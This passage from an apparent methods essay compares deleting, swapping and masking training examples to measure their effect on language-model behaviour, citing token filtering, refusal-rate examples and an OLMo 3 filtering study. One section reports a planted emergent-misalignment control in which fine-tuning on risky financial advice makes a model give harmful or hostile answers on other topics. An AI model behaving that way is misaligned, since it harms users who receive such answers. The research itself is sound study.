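The same problem affects the attempts to teach answers early, because Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model still got wrong. Any disturbance would push those scores up towards the level of guessing, about 25 per cent. This could explain why adding BM25 matches raised the smaller model's OpenBookQA score from 15.2 to 22.7 per cent, but the rise in its SciQ score from 20.4 to 47.1 per cent is too large to explain this way.

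The searches also found many documents that didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 rated between 10 and 61 per cent of sampled matches as sufficient to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. Its ratings agreed only moderately with a human reader's. Some of the facts that remained after the edits may have come from documents the searches missed, or from text the model was trained on before the rerun began.

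In another case study, on gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues made a much smaller edit. The models linked pronouns to professions more accurately when the pairing matched a stereotype. Changing "he" to "she", or the reverse, in documents that mentioned those professions narrowed the gap in accuracy for both models. Deleting the documents would also have removed most of what the text said about the professions, so a smaller gap would have been harder to interpret.

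### Hiding a token from the loss or from the model

An experimenter can also intervene on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in the corpus, then compared two ways of filtering them. Loss masking leaves the marked tokens in the text but gives them zero weight in the loss. The other method, which they call removal, also gives them zero weight but replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

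The difference arises because every token in a training text serves both as a target for the model to predict from the words before it and as context for predicting later words. If "amoxicillin" is masked in the sentence "She took amoxicillin and the fever went down", the model isn't trained to produce that word, but the word is still part of the context for predicting "fever". The gradient from "fever" passes back through the model's internal representation of "amoxicillin", so the model can learn that the word goes with fevers, which it can't do when the placeholder replaces the word.

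Both methods lowered medical ability, but removal made it harder to restore. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the removal model needed about four times as many tokens as the masking model to match an unfiltered one. This fits the idea that masking lets the model learn something about the masked words. After training to refuse medical questions, the removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masking model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Researchers who report only that "the medical tokens were filtered out" therefore leave it unclear which of these two quite different models they trained.

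Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens made models much worse at predicting medical text than filtering out whole documents did. With token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

In chess, masking also had a somewhat stronger effect than removing whole games. Marosi and Antal masked 90 per cent of the replies to check and found that their models learned later to escape check, after making more progress on the rest of the game. Removing games containing a check until the same share of replies was left caused a delay 78 to 87 per cent as long. If reading the masked replies had taught the models much of this skill, removing the games should have caused the longer delay. Masking random moves at the same density caused no delay, which is good evidence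 that the delay came from masking replies to check and not from having fewer targets.

### Copies that escape the search

A corpus edit can only change the passages that the experimenter finds. If other copies remain, a small effect may mean only that the model learned the same content from them. Rathi and Radford's classifier marked medical tokens in 77 per cent of documents. In 40 per cent of all documents, it marked some tokens but no more than a tenth. A document filter has to either keep most of these mixed documents, including their medical sentences, or discard a great deal of harmless text.

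*DETER* (2026) studies ways to suppress a subject during pretraining. With the usual compromise between missed documents and false alarms, its classifier would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in the corpus. The researchers therefore removed a fifth of all tokens. This caught 99 per cent of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents removed were medical. They note that a model's loss on a filtered subject falls quickly if even a few documents on it get through.

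Marosi and Antal's results suggest that copies late in the run may matter most. A chess model that had learned the rest of the game needed less than 1 per cent as many tokens as an untrained model to learn to escape check, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting the steps needed to restore the optimiser's state. However, the replies to check were returned to the training data all at once, and a few scattered copies may teach less.

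Misra and Mahowald tried to measure the effect of the phrases their search had missed. The search had found 17 of 18 instances in a hand-checked sample, but they assumed it had missed 300 in the whole corpus. They then replaced 300 of the real phrases with corrupted ones to see whether so few examples could teach a word order. Scores hardly changed. This suggests that the missed phrases had little effect, but it is not conclusive. Their main result is that models learn the real order more easily than the corrupted ones, so 300 real phrases could teach more than 300 corrupted ones.

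### A procedure for a corpus edit

1. Find the near-copies. Search the whole corpus for exact copies, then for long shared runs of words, then for paraphrases. Check by hand a sample from a much looser search, to estimate how many passages the main search missed. Changing one copy measures what it adds to the others, while changing all of them measures the effect of the information they share, so decide which question to ask before choosing the edits.

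2. Choose the filler. To test a whole document, use another from the same source. To test a claim, keep the document and change only the claim. Run the search from step 1 on the filler too, because a random document may repeat what the experimenter has just removed. If training will continue after the edited stretch, the filler shouldn't come from text that the model will read again later.

3. Keep length and position, counting in tokens, since two words of equal length may split into different numbers of tokens. Nadkarni and colleagues found a replacement with exactly the same number of tokens for over 96 per cent of documents. If no exact match exists, the experimenter can keep the difference local. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how its researchers put 7,814 documents into OLMo 2's training text. Each copy took the place of one or more chunks of 4,096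 tokens, any space left over kept the original tokens, and all other chunks stayed the same and in the same order.

4. Add a random-edit control. Make the same kind of edit to the same number of randomly chosen documents of similar length, with filler from the same source, and rerun from the same checkpoint. Repeat these runs, the runs with the chosen edit and the runs on the original text equally often, and report the selection advantage. For the pronoun experiment, the control would swap as many pronouns in documents that mention none of the professions.

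## Deciding which intervention answers the question

The choice between deleting and swapping an example depends on whether the experimenter wants to compare the original dataset with one that lacks the example or with one where the example is different. A random-edit control doesn't help with this choice, because it works for both interventions. There are good arguments for each, and redundant data complicates both.

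### The case for deletion

Deleting an example doesn't require the experimenter to write a replacement, so nobody can suspect them of choosing one that gives a striking result. Deletion is still implicitly a swap, but a rule determines in advance what the example is compared against.

Deletion also fits questions about consent, copyright and data withdrawal. If an author asks a developer to remove a book from the training set, both may want to know how the model would behave without the book and with nothing added in its place. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that researchers have also used leave-one-out effects to check whether automated decisions are fair.

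Removal matches the question less closely in pretraining, where the developer would replace the book with other text, so the realistic alternative is a swap. If reviews and long quotations of the book remain in the corpus, removing the book may hardly change the model. That result correctly shows whether withdrawing the book would make a difference, but not how much the model learned from it.

A third advantage of measuring a leave-one-out effect is that it excludes the influence of any replacement example. In the knife case, the helpful answer that was swapped in produced more than half of the replacement effect.

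One objection to deletion is that it changes the amount of data and sometimes the training schedule. The experimenter can largely avoid this when deleting a single example but not when deleting a quarter of the dataset, where a comparison with random deletions is essential. Hammoudeh and Lowd also list the computation required for retraining and the noise between runs as weaknesses of leave-one-out, but both affect swapping just as much.

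Redundancy is a more serious problem. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang and colleagues argue that deleting an example removes only its unique information and leaves whatever it shares with other examples. They regard the zero influence of a perfectly fitted point as a failure of deletion. Zero is also the correct answer to the narrow question of how much the fit depended on that point while its neighbours were in the training set.

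### Two copies of one refusal

Suppose the company's 1,000 fine-tuning examples include two identical copies of the knife refusal. The figures in the table are invented, but they agree with the earlier case, in which the rate was 90 per cent with one refusal and 50 per cent with none.

| Training data | Refusals on knife questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Both refusals kept | 92 |
| One deleted | 90 |
| Both deleted | 50 |
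| One replaced with a soup recipe | 90 |
| One replaced with a helpful answer to the same prompt | 60 |

An example is necessary for a behaviour within a given dataset if removing the example eliminates the behaviour. It is sufficient if adding it to data that lack it produces the behaviour. When the behaviour is measured as a rate, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree.

Deleting one copy lowers the rate by 2 points, so neither copy is necessary while the other remains. The company would be wrong to conclude from this that training on the refusal had no effect. A null result from a single pair of runs would be even weaker evidence, because the effect of one deletion may show only in averages over many runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found.

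Deleting both copies lowers the rate from 92 to 50 per cent, so at least one copy was necessary for that 42-point difference. The other 50 points have a different source. Comparing the two deletions also tests sufficiency, because the dataset with one copy is the dataset with none plus one refusal. That refusal raises the rate by 40 points, so one is enough for nearly the whole effect, at least with these 998 other examples and this pretrained model.

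*CUPID* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's training data, defines leave-one-out influence and "add-one-in" influence as separate quantities but estimates both with the same influence formula, reversing only the sign. For the knife refusals, removing one of two copies lowers the rate by 2 points, while adding the first copy raises it by 40. Reversing the sign of either number would give a very poor estimate of the other.

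Swapping in the soup recipe gives the same result as deleting one copy, so again the copy wasn't necessary. If the two results had differed, the company would have needed to ask whether the recipe was neutral. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that examples of one class can help a model recognise another by contrast. A helpful answer about soup could likewise teach the model which requests not to refuse.

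Swapping one refusal for a helpful answer to the same prompt lowers the refusal rate by 32 points. Deleting the refusal lowers the rate by only 2 points, so the other 30 come from adding the helpful answer. The swap therefore shows that the remaining refusal isn't sufficient to keep the rate near 90 per cent when the data also contain a helpful answer, but it doesn't show that the replaced refusal was necessary.

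*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this case. It divides the data into groups of interchangeable examples and assumes that the model incurs a fixed penalty ρ for each group missing from the training set. In any group with two or more members, every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. The Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over all the orders in which the examples could be added, gives each of the m members ρ/m. The knife refusals nearly fit this model. A copy adds 40 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each copy has a Shapley value of 21 points. This divides the credit fairly, but no experiment on a single copy in this dataset would produce a change of 21 points.

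Bai and Zhi also conclude that a single score per example can't show which examples duplicate each other. In a test with ten groups, picking the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups, while picking ten with a method that accounted for earlier picks covered 9.7. A deletion experiment, by contrast, may show no effect unless it removes every member of a group. Real documents rarely replace each other as completely as the model assumes, so partial overlap will usually shrink a leave-one-out effect rather than erase it.

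### The case for swaps

A swap keeps the number of examples fixed, and also the number of tokens if the replacement is the same length. It can also isolate one property, because the effects of whatever the original and the replacement share largely cancel. This is useful when a feature is repeated across many documents. Editing the feature out of all of them leaves the rest of their text to train on, whereas deleting them may remove half the corpus.

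A swap can also show the direction of an effect. In an experiment like Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun edits, researchers could change "she" to "he" in documents about nurses for one set of training runs and make the reverse edit for another. If the two edits move the behaviour measure in opposite directions, a general disturbance to training is an unlikely explanation.

The usual criticism of swapping is that the result depends on the replacement. This isn't a problem when the alternative is part of the question, as when a developer wants to know what would have happened with a different response to the same prompt. But if the experimenter has no particular alternative in mind, two laboratories could choose different replacements and correctly report different effects for the same example, which is a weakness of the method.

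When the replacement is strong, the result may show what new text in that position can teach the model instead of what the original taught it. Even a large selection advantage doesn't rule this out, because the chosen prompts may be good places for new text even if their old responses had little effect, as seems to have happened in Luo and colleagues' rewriting experiments. The experimenter can check this by also deleting the same examples, though a swap may be a larger intervention than a deletion.

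### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published an attempt to remove habits from a chatbot by deleting the training documents responsible for them. They started with the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from the end of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save compute, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1 per cent sample of the published fine-tuning data, and trained only a small set of added parameters.

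They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked all the documents with several attribution methods, including EK-FAC, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language model that judged each document. They then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

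Targeted removal rarely beat random removal, except for refusal. Removing 2,500 top-ranked documents didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 documents (0.2 per cent) combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". In a longer test on presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee removed more and more documents, and the behaviour declined at about the same rate whether they used a language model to pick the documents or picked them at random. Without the random control, they could have mistaken the effect of less fine-tuning for the effect of the chosen documents.

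Removing documents can also appear to work when the fine-tuning run itself has failed. In one run, removing the documents that the probe ranked highest for references to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour. But the retrained model scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too, so the fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant. Measuring a few unrelated behaviours is an easy way to catch such failures.

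Rosser and Lee also tried their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice also gives harmful or hostile answers on other subjects. They then used each method to remove 6,000 documents.

| How they chose the 6,000 removals | Financial documents left | Misaligned answers (%) |
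|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72 |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15 |
| Activation-based method | 1,942 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65 |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0 |
| Known source | 0 | 0 |

Random removal took out half the financial documents but lowered the misalignment rate by only a quarter, so those documents were highly redundant. The judge and the probe can clearly find a concentrated source. EK-FAC did little better than chance, so its failure on the OLMo habits is weak evidence about whether responsible documents exist. The control is also easier than the main test because the bad documents made up half the data and were all of one kind, and the experimenters could remove all of them. A closer control would plant a habit in a few per cent of the OLMo documents and remove a tenth.

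Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the null results. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through faint signals spread over nearly all the documents, or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. They favour the second. Most of the habits still appeared when they fine-tuned on coding problems alone or on reasoning problems alone. For some habits, just starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," closed the gap with the fine-tuned model. As in the knife case, no other slice of the data was necessary for the habits that either set of problems was sufficient to produce.

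Filtering was somewhat more effective when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, which fits the persona explanation. That explanation fits the habit of validating feelings less well. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that fine-tuning taught this habit, yet filtering the fine-tuning data after mid-training did not remove it.

Fine-tuning on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal, and removing the top-ranked documents from the full data reduced it. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked quarter of the documents to the coding data, refusal returned. Together, the removal and addition experiments are the study's best causal evidence, because they test the same documents for both necessity and sufficiency. A separate run that added a random quarter instead would show how much of the return depended on the ranking.

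They also tried a swap, stripping every bold marker from the training data. The share of answers containing bold text didn't fall. If the result holds, it is more informative than the deletions, because the edit left no other bold documents that could have produced the habit instead, and it barely changed the amount of data. It would mean the markers in the fine-tuning data weren't necessary for the habit. However, the measure is coarse, because an answer with one bold word counts as much as an answer with twenty.

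A commenter on the post reported the opposite result from a quick, informal replication done with Claude, in which removing the markers from the right documents did reduce bolding. The commenter believed that the original test had edited only the coding data, in which case bold text in other documents could explain the null result, but this doesn't match the post's description. The starting rates also differ. The commenter found that the model used bold in 69 per cent of answers before fine-tuning, but cited a rise from 29 to 96 per cent in the original study. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors. Until someone establishes which documents each test edited, the bolding result is weak evidence for either side.

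The deletion results directly answer the question of a developer who hoped to remove a habit by discarding a tenth of the data, at least for this small-scale version of fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence of what the model learned from the discarded documents.

### The same dispute about parts of a model

Researchers who study the inner workings of trained models face a similar choice. To test whether a component matters for a task, they ablate it, which means overwriting its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on a single other input.

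In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of intervention. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does one job by itself. This one completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had ablated the rest of the network by replacing its activations with averages, and found that the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100 per cent.

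Whether a connection in a model seems necessary can depend on the type of ablation, as a tiny model with a known program shows. The model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore replaces this information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the model fails and the connection seems essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", and that researchers must decide whether working out the position is part of that task.

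Swapping a training example for a minimally edited version works like resample ablation, because it keeps whatever the model would learn from either version. Deleting the example removes that too. Experimenters should delete the example if they want to count this shared learning as part of its effect, and swap it if they want only the effect of the edited detail.

Removing a training example is only partly analogous to zero-ablating part of a network. The main objection to zero ablation is that it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the output may be noise. This objection hardly applies to removing a training example, because a dataset with 999 examples is as ordinary as one with 1,000. Replacing the example with random characters would make the dataset much more unusual than removing it would.

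Ablating a component leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining without an example lets the remaining examples shape new weights, which can make up for the missing one. An experimenter can also replace a component's output with its mean, because the mean is a valid input for the next component. Documents can't be averaged in this way, so the experimenter has to make separate swaps and average their results. Retraining results take a lot of compute to interpret because they vary between seeds, while an ablation takes one more pass through a finished model and avoids that variation.

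### When the model shapes its later data

The comparisons so far assume that the intervention doesn't change the later training data. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning and in any other training process where the model's answers affect what it learns from next.

Suppose a chatbot learns from its users' ratings and at first gives overlong answers to 20 per cent of questions. Training on an early example, in which a user praises an overlong answer, raises this to 40 per cent. Users then complain, and training on the complaints lowers it to 5 per cent. If the experimenter removes the early example but keeps the recorded complaints, the rate might fall to zero, so the example appears to have made the chatbot slightly worse. But without the example there would have been few complaints. If the experimenter removes it and lets the retrained chatbot collect new ratings, the rate might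 stay at 20 per cent, so the example appears to have made the chatbot much better. Both answers would be correct, because only the second includes the example's effect on later ratings.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls the first comparison replay and the second conditional intervention. It proves that their effects can have opposite signs even in a two-round bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. It also proves that, in general, no amount of information from replays can determine the effect of a conditional intervention, because replays don't show how the later data would have changed.

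There are two exceptions. The gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice. And if the learner affects later data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices are known, the experimenter can reweight the recorded data instead of collecting more. The recorded data must cover every sequence of events the changed learner might produce. Rege changes only the weight of an example, but a swap requires the same decision about the later data.

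### From the question to the experiment

| Question | Intervention | Replacement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the model behave differently without this example? | Delete it or give it zero weight | None | The same deletion applied to random examples |
| Would it behave differently without this information? | Delete every copy and paraphrase | None, or filler from the same source if the token budget is fixed | Deletion of as many random examples of similar length |
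| Is this example worth more than ordinary data? | Replace it | Several random draws from the same source | The same swaps for random examples |
| Did one claim, word or style cause the behaviour? | Edit it wherever it occurs | A minimal edit of equal length | An edit of similar size that keeps the property |
| What if the developer had answered differently? | Replace the response | The answer the developer would have given | The same kind of answer placed in random examples |
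| Did the old response cause the behaviour, or only the new one change it? | Delete some runs' examples and replace them in others | The planned new text | Both interventions on random examples |
| Is the example enough to produce the behaviour? | Add it to data without it or its copies | None, or put it in place of a neutral text | Addition of a matched example without the property |
| What if the model had gone on to collect different data? | Change the example, then collect new data | None, or the alternative event | Repeated collection without the change |

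A report on any of these experiments should state:

- the behaviour measure, and the point in training at which the experimenter took it;
- exactly what happened to the example, including what filled the gap and whether the divisor, the number of steps or the order of the data changed;
- the replacement texts, their lengths in tokens and how the experimenter chose them;
- how the experimenter searched for copies and paraphrases, and roughly how many remained;
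- the number of seeds, whether the runs were paired, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty;
- the result of the same intervention on random examples and, for a swap, the result of deleting the chosen ones;
- for a null result, the smallest effect the experiment could have detected, and whether the method found a planted effect of similar size;
- whether later data stayed fixed, if the model could have influenced them.
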